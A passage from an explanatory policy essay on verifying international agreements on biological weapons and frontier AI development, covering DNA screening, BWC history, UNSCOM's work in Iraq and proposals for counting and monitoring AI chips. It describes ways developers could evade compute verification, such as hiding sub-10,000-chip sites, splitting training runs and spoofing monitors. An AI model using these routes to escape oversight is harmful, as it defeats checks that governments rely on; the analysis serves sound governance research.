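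A coalition that covers only some DNA suppliers is still useful. Most people who might misuse DNA are not expert at finding suppliers, and each refusal delays them and leaves a record. But the coalition's benefit depends heavily on its last few members, who are the hardest to recruit.

### Market access

Macron has proposed making membership a condition of access to members' markets. A developer or country could stay out, but it would lose customers.

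The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, is a good precedent from finance. It began with 16 members and now has about 40, and more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow its standards, though no treaty obliges them to. The task force publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Banks then treat business with those countries as risky and expensive, so governments change their laws to get off the lists.

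The method works because almost everyone needs American and European banks. With AI, the six states in the Paris Call are the dependent ones, because they buy frontier models from American companies. The import bans that Trager and colleagues proposed would face the same problem. France, Finland and the Netherlands also could not easily set conditions on market access on their own, since they share a single market with the other EU members. The EU as a whole would have more weight, with about 450 million people, and it already applies its own AI law to foreign developers that sell there. But Washington has shown that it will object, and it could respond with tariffs or tighter limits on chips.

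Control over market access gives governments even less leverage over models that anyone can download. A Chinese developer that gives its model away earns little from European customers, so it would lose little if it could no longer sell to them.

Coalitions can also attract members by offering benefits. The Paris Peace Forum (2025) presented a proposal by Bengio and researchers from several European institutions for states to pool computing power, data and talent to develop advanced AI together. A country might accept strict testing in return for a share in a frontier model that it could never build alone. But the partners would first have to build a model good enough to justify accepting those tests.

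The same idea looks much more practical for DNA synthesis. Researchers in the United States and Europe are among the industry's most important customers, and screening costs a company far less than losing them would. If both governments told their scientists to buy only from companies that screen every order, even a seller in a country with no screening law would have a strong reason to comply, and it would then screen orders from everywhere else too. Because World Trade Organization rules encourage governments to base technical regulations on international standards, a requirement based on the ISO standard would also be easier to defend in a trade dispute.

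The 2024 American framework was an early version of this, but its revision stalled. Even a complete version could not constrain a supplier whose customers all live outside the coalition, or a laboratory that already owns a machine without screening.

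## Can outsiders check that laboratories are not making biological weapons?

Companies that screen DNA orders can turn away suspicious customers, but they cannot see what governments do in their own laboratories. The BWC, which took effect in 1975, was the first treaty to ban an entire category of weapons, but it has no inspectors.

Checking is politically difficult because many governments do not want foreigners inside laboratories that hold military or commercial secrets. It is also technically difficult because a team making a vaccine and a team making a weapon may grow the same organism in the same equipment. An inspector who sees everything in the room may still not know which one the team is making.

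### What the convention bans

Parties to the BWC promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or keep biological weapons, and never to help anyone else do so. Each must also take the measures needed to prevent such work on its own territory, so the ban also covers companies and private laboratories. Article X requires parties to share equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful biology, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025).

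The 1972 convention's general purpose criterion forbids anything relevant to the treaty unless it is held for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. For example, a laboratory may keep a small sample of a dangerous germ to test a vaccine, but not a large stock that no medical work explains. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), one of the analyst Richard Guthrie's daily reports, points out that the criterion also covers pathogens that nobody has discovered yet. The convention therefore covers engineered pathogens without any amendment.

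The drawback is that inspectors would have to judge why a laboratory has what it has, because they could not work from a list of forbidden objects.

### Consultation, complaints and declarations

A government that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations under Article V. Cuba did this in 1997, when it accused the United States of releasing a crop pest from an aircraft. The parties met in Geneva and studied both sides' evidence. The chairman reported that they could not reach a definite conclusion, partly because the subject was technical and so much time had passed.

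The next step is a complaint to the Security Council under Article VI. Parties have promised to cooperate with any investigation the Council opens (United Nations, 2004), but any permanent member can veto opening one. Russia lodged the only complaint so far, in 2022.

Parties also exchange yearly declarations, called confidence-building measures, about high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks, relevant laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories. At most 113 of the 189 parties (60%) have filed in a single year. Before 2021, no more than half filed in any year, according to *BWC confidence building measures*. Governments disagree about whether they have to file, because the declarations are a political commitment and not a legal one.

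No one is formally tasked with analysing the declarations. A state can restrict access to its declaration to other parties, and 74 of the 113 states that submitted one did so, according to the Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*. Researchers and journalists can therefore read declarations from 39 countries, about a fifth of the parties.

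The Implementation Support Unit collects the declarations and organises the meetings. It has had four posts since 2022, when the parties agreed to add one. The OPCW has about 500 staff.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the BWC's official documents, along with the United States and Britain. It ratified the treaty in 1975 while expanding the largest biological weapons programme in history, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Part of the programme operated through an officially civilian organisation.

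In 1979 an outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. The United States suspected a leak from a military laboratory and raised it with Moscow, which blamed contaminated meat. The BWC had no means of settling the question, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. The truth came out because people left the programme and the government changed. A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak. American researchers who visited that year mapped the victims' locations, which formed a narrow line downwind of the laboratory.

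Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's sites. British and American experts saw several of Russia's civilian sites, but the arrangement broke down in the mid-1990s without Russia opening its military laboratories. The US State Department still judges that Russia has an offensive programme. Russia denies this, and outsiders have no agreed procedure for finding out who is right.

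### The protocol that failed in 2001

In 1991 the parties to the convention asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study whether verification was scientifically and technically possible. The experts assessed 21 measures, such as declarations, satellite images, sampling and inspections. They reported in 1993 that no single measure would be enough but that some combinations could make the convention more effective.

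At a special conference in 1994, the European Union called these results an "excellent foundation" and proposed talks on a verification protocol, according to the United Nations record. It also pointed out that VEREX had not dealt with the alleged use of weapons. The conference set up the Ad Hoc Group, open to all parties, to negotiate a text.

The talks moved slowly. Under a draft from the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997), each state would have sent a first declaration to a "future Organization" within 60 days. The number 60 and even the word "verification" were in square brackets, which diplomats put around wording they have not agreed on. By 2001 the chairman had produced a complete compromise text of about 200 pages, under which states would have declared their biodefence programmes and certain other facilities. A new organisation would have visited some declared sites at random, with advance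 notice, and could have investigated a suspected breach if a party asked.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the text and said that no redrafting would fix it. He gave three main reasons:

- The protocol would not catch cheats, because a state could keep its weapons work away from declared sites.
- Visits would put American biodefence secrets and companies' confidential information at risk.
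- Other countries could use the protocol to attack the controls that the United States and its allies place on exports of sensitive biological equipment.

The first reason has some merit, since a short, announced visit to a declared site would probably have found nothing in the Soviet case. But the protocol's supporters did not expect visits alone to expose a programme. They argued that a state with something to hide would have to file false declarations every year, which other governments could compare with their own intelligence. The protocol would also have allowed investigations at undeclared sites.

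To protect secrets, the draft let a host cover sensitive equipment during a visit, though drug companies doubted that this would be enough. Six weeks after Mahley's speech, *The New York Times* reported that the United States had been running secret biodefence projects, which American officials considered legal. Critics answered that such secret work makes other governments suspicious, and that a duty to declare it would have helped the United States as well.

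That December the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the parties suspended their conference for a year. Other governments had been willing to continue, and CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting of States* (2025) notes that they could have done so if decisions had not required consensus. However, a protocol without the United States would have left out the world's largest biotechnology industry.

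### How inspectors caught Iraq

The UN was carrying out inspections in Iraq while diplomats were still arguing about whether inspections could work. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council required it, as a condition of the ceasefire, to give up its biological, chemical and long-range missile programmes under the supervision of a UN Special Commission (UNSCOM). Iraq said it had no biological weapons.

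For more than three years, UNSCOM, the UN commission inspecting Iraq's weapons programmes, could not prove that Iraq had a biological weapons programme. Its teams visited a plant that Iraq had declared as civilian and that later turned out to be the main factory. They found grounds for suspicion but no weapons.

The breakthrough came from trade records. Laboratories grow bacteria in a nutrient mixture called growth medium. Hospitals need small amounts of it to diagnose infections, and UNSCOM calculated that Iraq's hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. Records from foreign suppliers showed that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes in 1988 alone. Iraq claimed that the medium was for hospitals but could not account for about 17 tonnes of it.

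UNSCOM took this discrepancy to the Security Council in April 1995. In July Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents but denied putting them into weapons. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had made the weapons as well and handed over many documents. Inspectors supervised the demolition of the factory in 1996.

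Accounting forced the first confession before the defection, although people often credit the defector with exposing the programme. The defection then brought out much of the rest.

UNSCOM had powers that no BWC party has ever offered to foreign inspectors. It could enter any site without notice, interview staff, take samples, copy documents and fly its own aircraft over the country. Foreign governments helped it trace what their companies had sold to Iraq. Iraq could not sell its oil freely until the Council was satisfied, and American and British forces were stationed nearby. Even so, Iraq obstructed the inspectors, who took four years to get the first admission. Tracing imports also works better for large programmes than for small ones, which might never import enough to stand out.

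Inspectors could show that Iraq had lied about its biological weapons programme, but not that the programme had ended. When they left in 1998, some of the growth medium was still unexplained. This gap in the accounts had exposed a real programme in 1995, and in 2002 a British government dossier cited it as a reason to fear that Iraq still had one, although the programme no longer existed. After the invasion of 2003, an American-led search found no stocks. It concluded that Iraq had probably destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, but without keeping records that could prove it.

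### Why most alarms would be false

A worldwide inspectorate would face this problem on a much larger scale because nearly all laboratories are honest. The following figures are illustrative, not estimates of how many sites cheat or how good inspectors are.

Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 sites are making weapons, and that inspections catch 90% of those 10 but also wrongly flag 5% of the honest sites, perhaps because the paperwork is poor or a piece of equipment has no obvious use. Inspectors would flag 9 sites that are making weapons and about 500 that are not, so fewer than one flag in fifty would be correct.

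A flag from such an inspection should therefore lead to more questions and not to an accusation. If inspectors run a second check on the flagged sites, and then a third on those that fail again, the picture changes quickly:

| Check | Cheating sites flagged | Honest sites flagged | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, at all 10,000 sites | 9 | about 500 | about 2% |
| Second, at the 509 flagged sites | about 8 | about 25 | about 24% |
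| Third, at the 33 still flagged | about 7 | about 1 | about 85% |

The price is that three of the ten cheats now escape, because each check misses some of them.

These figures also hold only if the checks make unrelated mistakes. If an honest laboratory looks suspicious because it owns an unusual machine, a second team that inspects the same machine will probably flag the laboratory again. Later checks therefore have to use a different kind of evidence, such as purchase records, interviews or samples. UNSCOM did this in Iraq when it moved from looking at buildings to counting imports.

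Inspectors can also make their flags more reliable by choosing where to go. If intelligence narrowed the search to 100 sites, 5 of which were cheating, the same inspection would flag 4 or 5 cheating sites and about 5 honest ones, so roughly half the flags would be correct after a single visit. Random visits are a poor way to find a hidden programme, but they may still deter cheating and let honest laboratories show that they are honest.

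Supporters and opponents of the 2001 protocol can both use this example. Opponents can point out that 500 honest sites, many of them companies with trade secrets, would have to open their records to clear their names. Supporters can answer that most alarms in tax and customs work are also false, and that the damage depends on what happens after a site is flagged. A private request for an explanation harms a laboratory far less than a public accusation at the Security Council.

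### Investigating alleged use

The UN has stronger powers when someone may have used a biological weapon. The Secretary-General can then start an investigation without a Security Council decision, according to PRIF (2026), a German peace research institute. This means no permanent member can veto an investigation, but a government can still refuse to let the team in. The General Assembly created this mechanism in 1987, and the Security Council endorsed it in 1988.

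The mechanism depends on people who have other jobs. In July 2026 its list had 649 qualified experts, 139 consultants and 102 laboratories, all nominated by governments, according to UNODA's *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026). That month, 16 of the experts took a two-week course in Johannesburg on collecting samples, recording everyone who handled them and interviewing witnesses. It was the seventh course since 2022. If the others were of similar size, about a sixth of the experts on the list have taken one.

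Voluntary contributions, mostly from Canada and a few European countries, fund training. UNODA scheduled a first simulation exercise for the week of 30 November 2026 in Brindisi, Italy.

The mechanism's record so far is with chemical weapons. In its best-known case, in Syria in 2013, the team waited almost five months for permission to enter. It was in Damascus when a much larger attack took place nearby. Within weeks it confirmed the use of sarin, but its mandate did not allow it to say who was responsible.

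Biological cases would probably be harder. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins in Laos and Cambodia. Neither Laos nor Cambodia admitted UN experts, who interviewed refugees in Thailand and could not settle the matter. Other scientists later argued that the yellow spots witnesses had described on leaves were bee droppings. Investigators would also have to rule out a natural outbreak, which is hard without early access, as the unfinished search for the origin of COVID-19 shows.

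In 2020, Russia's Permanent Mission to the United Nations argued for a General Assembly resolution that would have changed how the mechanism works. Among other things, it would have let the Security Council ask the Secretary-General to investigate biological cases. Opponents feared this would weaken the mechanism's independence, and the resolution did not pass.

The prospect of an investigation may deter some governments from launching an attack, but the mechanism does not give anyone the right to visit a laboratory where scientists are developing a weapon that has not been used.

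### The Working Group

The parties returned to verification in December 2022, after avoiding it for 21 years. They set up a Working Group to develop "specific and effective measures, including possible legally binding measures", and gave it 60 days of substantive talks over four years. The group covers seven topics, from help for poorer countries to compliance and verification. All its recommendations need consensus.

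The draft report would set up two permanent mechanisms, one to review scientific developments and the other to help countries develop biology for peaceful purposes, and would enlarge the support unit. It would not create an inspectorate. Instead, it would have the parties set up another working group on verification at their next review conference, in 2027. So the best available outcome is better scientific advice and an agreement to keep negotiating on verification.

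Delegations had agreed or provisionally agreed on about half of the text in December 2025 and 75% in February 2026. By the end of the August session the figure was 93.5%, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). This figure overstates their progress, because the delegations left the hardest disputes to the end. If the report as a whole fails, no state is committed to any paragraph it accepted.

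Delegations disagree about whether verification should be legally binding. Some insist that no voluntary system could be effective, while others think a legal core could work alongside voluntary measures. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that the United States raised questions about the words "legally binding" in August. In February it had proposed that verification cover only the ban itself and the duty to destroy existing weapons (Articles I and II). Many delegations objected, including some that also want to check whether rich countries are honouring Article X. By the end of August, delegations had agreed on most of the subjects the future group would discuss.

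The dispute about transfers is decades old. Importing countries complain that others deny them equipment for peaceful work, and they want a way to challenge refusals. Exporting countries want to decide for themselves whether a sale might help someone make a weapon. In August, India led a small group on the question, with the United States, France, Australia, Italy and Germany on one side and Cuba, Iran, Belarus and China on the other. The two sides moved closer but did not finish. The United Nations transcript of the final meeting shows that they still disagreed over single words. One draft sentence said that an advisory group "should" report on cooperation with poorer countries, but the United States and Germany wanted "may" and Iran wanted something stronger.

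Delegations disagree about whether the new scientific body should work by consensus. Russia wants it to, and asked to keep a paragraph in brackets until the delegations had settled the point. Germany proposed putting the words "by consensus" in brackets wherever they appeared. The worry is that under consensus a single government could block scientific findings too. A related question is whether the parties' yearly meeting may take decisions or must leave them to the review conference, which normally meets every five years. The yearly meeting is a cautionary example, since in December 2025 it could not agree on its programme of work, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties (2025).

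Guthrie named Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected to the general direction of the draft in recent sessions. But the United States also held up several points. It opposed letting non-party donors, such as the EU, pay into the fund for poorer countries, although every other delegation that spoke supported the idea.

It also wanted to delete a reference to the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, ten principles for scientists' codes of conduct that Tianjin University in China and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the United States developed with an international network of science academies. Under these non-binding principles, scientists should consider how others could misuse their work. China had wanted the parties to "endorse" the guidelines and said it could retreat no further than "acknowledge". Iran suggested "take note". Since American and Chinese scientists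 wrote the guidelines together, the argument seems to have had little to do with their content.

The Working Group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and at the start of that month its outcome was undecided. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie doubts that many parties would pay for another four years of talks after a failure. Some delegates have already raised the possibility of moving the work to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons but not their possession. That would suit investigations of alleged attacks but work poorly for checks on laboratories.

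NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) stresses that even an agreement would be only a beginning, because the new bodies would need money, expertise and political support. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who chairs the group, wants the 2027 conference to put parts of the report into effect immediately. Otherwise they could have to wait for the next conference, in 2032. He opened the August session by pointing to reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature.

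### The American proposal for AI verification

In September 2025, Trump surprised people who work on the BWC by promising the General Assembly "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The United States had resisted binding verification since 2001. Russia called Trump's proposal "brilliant", but Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, found that the administration had taken no further action ten weeks later. He thinks AI cannot verify compliance by itself, because an observer often cannot tell legitimate research from a weapons programme. Some specialists now doubt that true verification is possible at all. Fluegel still saw the speech as a chance to draw a reluctant government into the talks.

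According to the Georgetown article, software could realistically translate the yearly declarations, compare them across countries and years, and point out omissions. It could also search scientific papers, patents, public budgets and procurement notices for sudden changes, such as a busy laboratory that stops publishing. Human analysts would review each result, and a government could then ask for an explanation under Article V. The article proposes a voluntary one-year trial that uses only information already available and involves no visits.

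This is a sensible use of the technology. UNSCOM found its best evidence by comparing what Iraq bought with what its hospitals needed, and software could make that comparison for many countries at once if governments shared their trade data.

But the system would have the same trouble with false alarms as the inspectors in the example. It would be cheap to run on every laboratory in the world, and it would produce a long list of mostly wrong leads. It would also find much more to flag in an open country that publishes many papers than in a secretive one. If it relied on public declarations, it would miss the 74 declarations that governments restrict.

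Governments would also have to trust whoever ran the system. A flagged country would want to know why, and few governments would accept a finding from an American company's model that they could not examine. The Georgetown article suggests that the country should receive the reasons and have time to reply in writing before any formal consultation.

A lead is useful only if someone can follow it up. In Iraq, the import records prompted a confession because inspectors were already in the country, had the right to go anywhere and were backed by sanctions. An AI system could produce equivalent evidence, but under the present Biological Weapons Convention the accused government could decline to explain it. Inspectors would need a legal right of access to investigate further, and in August 2026 the American delegation was still questioning the words "legally binding".

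## Can outsiders check how AI is being developed?

Inspectors would find frontier AI developers more easily than biological laboratories, because training a frontier model takes a very large building full of specialised chips. They would have more trouble finding out what the chips are doing, because from outside, a data centre training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather.

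No government has agreed to let foreign inspectors check its AI data centres, so the evidence on whether such checks would work comes from designs, bench tests and a few trials with willing companies. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. Engineers have since built early versions of some of the equipment needed.

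### What inspectors would have to confirm

An agreement might ask inspectors to confirm that nobody has trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power, that developers tested each model before using it, and that a country has declared all its data centres.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate checking what a developer has declared from finding what it has left out. Checking a declaration is easier, since inspectors can compare it with other evidence. To rule out undeclared work, they have to look for unknown chips and also account for all the time on known ones, because a developer could run a banned project at night in a data centre it had declared.

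A testing rule also needs two checks, one that the developer reported the results honestly and another that the model it tested is the one it went on to use. Baker and colleagues add that checking cannot show whether the rule was a good one. A model could stay under the computing limit, pass every required test and still be dangerous.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, sort the methods by whose cooperation they need. A government can study satellite images on its own, but it needs the other government's consent to visit a site and the chipmakers' help to change the chips.

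| Method | What it can show | How ready it is | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns each chip and where it is | Feasible for new chips, much harder for those already sold | How much computing power a company or army has |
| Satellite and power data | That a large data centre exists | In use for other purposes | The size of a site |
| On-site inspection | The number and type of chips, and signs of tampering | Nuclear and chemical treaties offer models | Equipment, layout and security |
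| Records kept by chips | Which training run a chip worked on | Needs research and new chip software | Details of the model, if the protection fails |
| Re-running part of a computation | Whether the developer described its work truthfully | Pilots under way | Code, data and the model, unless the re-run is protected |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden projects and false declarations | Could start now | Whatever the person knows |

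### How many chips a banned run needs

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements. Four of them cap training compute, at levels from 10²⁴ operations in the MIRI treaty to 10²⁷ in the two most permissive.

A developer would need roughly 370,000 H100 chips to reach the highest ceiling, 10²⁷ operations, in 90 days. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes 3.5 × 10¹⁴ useful ones. At that rate, each chip would complete about 2.7 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). Together, the chips would draw about 370 megawatts, as much electricity as some 300,000 American homes use.

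A lower ceiling or a more patient developer changes the result a great deal:

| Size of run (operations) | Chips needed over 90 days | Chips needed over a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 370,000 | 90,000 |
| 10²⁶ | 37,000 | 9,000 |
| 10²⁵ | 3,700 | 900 |
| 10²⁴ | 370 | 90 |

Satellites become unreliable for finding data centres with fewer than about 10,000 chips because, as Koopmanschap and Barten explain, data centres are recognised by their cooling equipment. Ten thousand chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but need cooling towers or large water chillers. A cooling tower stands out on a building that size, since only 3% of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have one. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. One researcher's image-recognition program found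 every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test set but missed all four smaller ones.

Electricity records can also narrow a search, but someone still has to find out what is in the building. A site with 10,000 chips draws 10 megawatts day and night, which distinguishes it from an office block but not from a cryptocurrency mine, a paper mill or a smelter.

All of this assumes that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a secret government facility of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. A training run that needs 370,000 chips would use far more. So for now outsiders could probably enforce a ceiling of 10²⁷ with the tools they have, but a ceiling of 10²⁴ would depend almost entirely on inspectors, informants and a complete register of chips.

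With a register of new chips, governments would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Wasil and colleagues cite as a model the American programme Blue Lantern, in which officials check the buyers of exported defence equipment before and after delivery. Rivals could see from the register how much computing power each army has, which is one reason a government might refuse to join.

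### Why a few hundred checks can be enough

Once inspectors have a full list of chips, they can check a random sample. If 1% of the chips were used in a banned run, and examining any one of those chips would reveal it, then each randomly chosen chip has a 99% chance of not having been used. The chance that none of 300 chosen chips was used is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so checking 300 chips would have about a 95% chance of finding the violation.

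The number of chips inspectors need to check depends on the share used in the banned run, and is almost the same whether the owner has 30,000 chips or 3 million. If the run used only 0.1% of the owner's chips, inspectors would need to check about 3,000 for the same confidence.

The calculation assumes that a chip keeps evidence of what it did, which today's chips do not. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a way to add it:

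1. At random moments, software built into the chip copies the part of the model in its memory and stores a fingerprint of the copy. The fingerprint is a short code that identifies the copy without revealing what is in it.
2. The developer keeps the copies, along with a transcript of each training run that lists the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, read the fingerprints and look for signs of tampering.
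4. For each fingerprint, the developer has to produce the transcript of the run that led to it. Inspectors test whether the transcript is genuine and then check whether the run broke a rule.

The copies have to be made at random moments, because otherwise a developer could load a harmless model just before each one. Shavit assumes one copy every ten days on average. With monthly inspections, about 5% of the chips in a banned training run would have no copy to find, so the example would need about 315 checks instead of 300.

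Shavit also estimated the staff that a worldwide system would need. To have a 90% chance of catching any training run of 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, the system would need about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021. The estimate assumes that the world has 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The number of inspectors would have to grow with the world's total computing power.

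Small training runs take far more checks to catch. With 10 million H100 chips in the world, Shavit's formula gives about 6,000 checks a year to catch runs of just over 10²⁶ operations, and 2.4 million to catch runs the size of the one for GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020.

The design has two large gaps. Many chips already in use lack the security features it needs, and companies may be unable to add them. Scientists also use the same chips for work such as climate modelling, which the built-in software cannot easily distinguish from AI training. Shavit therefore expects that owners would have to exempt some chips, so the guarantee would cover only the chips they let inspectors monitor.

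Someone who owns a chip can also take their time attacking its security. Nvidia sold graphics cards with built-in software that limited cryptocurrency mining, and users had defeated the limit by 2022. Shavit responds that most attacks on a chip's hardware leave physical damage, which an inspector holding the chip could see.

### Visiting a data centre

Even if the chips keep no records, inspectors can visit to count them, compare serial numbers with the register and put seals on equipment that is supposed to stay switched off. The IAEA uses numbered seals on nuclear material in the same way. Wasil and colleagues also cite New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty that let the United States and Russia each carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors counted the warheads on particular missiles, and the narrow task limited what else they could learn.

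The comparison with missiles is limited because inspectors can count a missile's warheads, while a chip used on a banned model last month looks the same as any other. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors would probably need activity logs on the chips to detect banned training inside a declared data centre.

A government that does not want foreigners in a data centre could send the selected chips to a neutral site, after removing the parts that store data. This would protect the data centre's layout and security, and Shavit expects cautious owners to prefer it.

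### Re-running the work

If a developer declares that a data centre trained a certain model on certain data, inspectors can repeat a small part of the run and see whether they get the same result. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original.

Outsiders also have to check that the developer has declared all of its work. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the total computing from outside the chips, for example with power meters. If the declared runs account for only 70% of the computing that the meters imply, the developer has to explain the rest, which could include a banned project.

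Inspectors could also check the data that passes between machines. A network tap is a device attached to a cable that can record a fingerprint of all the data passing through, which inspectors could later compare with a re-run of the computation. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps on the cables linking a data centre to the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the site's value. Taps inside the building are harder because much more data moves between the chips.

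The developer will not send its model to a foreign government's computer for the re-run, and the government will not trust results from the developer's computer. Cankaya (2026) proposes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that each side supply computers it trusts, so that the work can be repeated on both sets and the results compared. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains that inspectors would hold only fingerprints of the evidence, while the developer kept the readable version. Harack and colleagues consider using a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected.

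### What the prototypes have shown

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026), the clearest published test so far, used only four chips in two machines. It examined whether network traffic can show that a data centre is serving customers and not training a model. Machines have to keep exchanging updates to the model during training, but each can work alone when answering questions.

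Training produced about 1 gigabyte of traffic a second between the two machines, roughly 100,000 times as much as answering questions, which produced about 10 kilobytes a second. Generating images came closest to the proposed limit of 1 megabyte a second, peaking at about 700 kilobytes. A training method designed to communicate less cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the remaining bursts still set off the alarm.

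This is encouraging for the narrow claim that a given set of machines is not doing large-scale training. But the monitor ran on the developer's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable" in that form. They tested only small models and did not test reinforcement learning, which improves a model through trial and error and consists mostly of running it.

Other engineers are working on the recording equipment. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes a test of whether one server could fingerprint all the traffic on a link carrying 400 gigabits a second. The server kept up when packets were 1,500 bytes or larger, which is realistic for a data centre, but fell behind when they were very small. The newest links are up to four times as fast, and this design would need roughly one server for each link.

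Amodo is also building a pilot that re-runs work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing operates a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes what it finds, including failures. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support such work. Amodo sells its engineering, so it benefits if the field succeeds, but the request suggests that developers see a use for these tools too.

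Some proposals have not been built, including a lock that would stop a large training run from starting until every party to an agreement had approved it electronically. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no prototype of the lock and no settled answer to what should happen when one party does not respond.

### Testing a model without seeing it

The rule that developers must test a model before using it has had a more realistic trial. Normally, either the developer gives the evaluator its model and risks theft, or the evaluator gives the developer its questions and risks the developer training the model to answer them. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) described a trial that avoided both risks.

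Google put its model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, into a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents are hidden even from the machine's operator. AVERI, a research institute that works on checking AI, and Singapore's AI safety institute tested the model with unpublished questions. The evaluators never saw the model, and Google never saw the questions or the answers, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software. OpenMined's earlier trial with Anthropic and the British institute in 2024 used GPT-2, a public model, so there were no real secrets to protect.

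The enclave ran on Google's own cloud service, which was fine for a trial among partners. A rival government would want to inspect the hardware, or use a site that neither side controlled. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was also a small model that Google had released the year before, so the trial did not involve a new model the company was anxious to protect. An enclave test does not show whether the developer later deploys the same model. Inspectors would have to confirm that with fingerprints or a re-run.

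### People who know

Interviews and whistleblowers need no new technology. Defectors helped expose the Iraqi and Soviet weapons programmes, and a large AI project also needs many people who understand it. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers and interviews as two of their six verification layers, along with intelligence work, chip records, network taps and sensors such as power meters. They want the layers to be independent, so that a trick that defeats one does not defeat the others.

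Paying whistleblowers helps bring them forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them between 10% and 30% of the penalties that result from their information. In 2016 the bank Merrill Lynch agreed to pay $415 million for misusing customers' money, and the commission later awarded $83 million to three people who had reported it.

A whistleblower would face a much greater risk in an authoritarian state, where the government could also stop staff from contacting anyone. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular in-person interviews, so that speaking to an inspector would not mark anyone as an informer. Baker and colleagues think the value of whistleblower programmes depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, while the value of interviews depends on whether those people can lie undetected. Limiting programmes to violations of the agreement would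 reduce the chance that employees pass on trade secrets.

### Where counting chips stops working

Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed for a given AI model falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 370,000 chips today would take about 14,000 in three years and fewer than 5,000 in four, which would be too few for satellites to find reliably. Because these reductions come from research, inspectors could try to check the research itself. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 ways to do so, including search warrants and reviews of training code, but warns that some are not ready and others may be undesirable.

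Developers may also be able to split a training run between many small sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that this makes it risky to exempt small data centres from monitoring. Harack and colleagues planned for this by assuming that developers could spread training over many places with little loss of efficiency.

A model can also improve a lot after its main training run, through reinforcement learning or further training on specialised data. This takes much less computing, and the MIRI treaty sets a separate, lower limit of 10²³ operations for it. A limit on training doesn't restrict how people use existing models. A company could run thousands of copies of a permitted model to do weapons research or design its successor, and Wasil and colleagues leave detecting forbidden uses to future work.

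Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, checks at data centres come too late because people can run some models on their own computers. Shavit considers it "highly unacceptable" to police this through the hardware, since that would mean monitoring what private citizens do on their machines. Any required tests must therefore happen before release.

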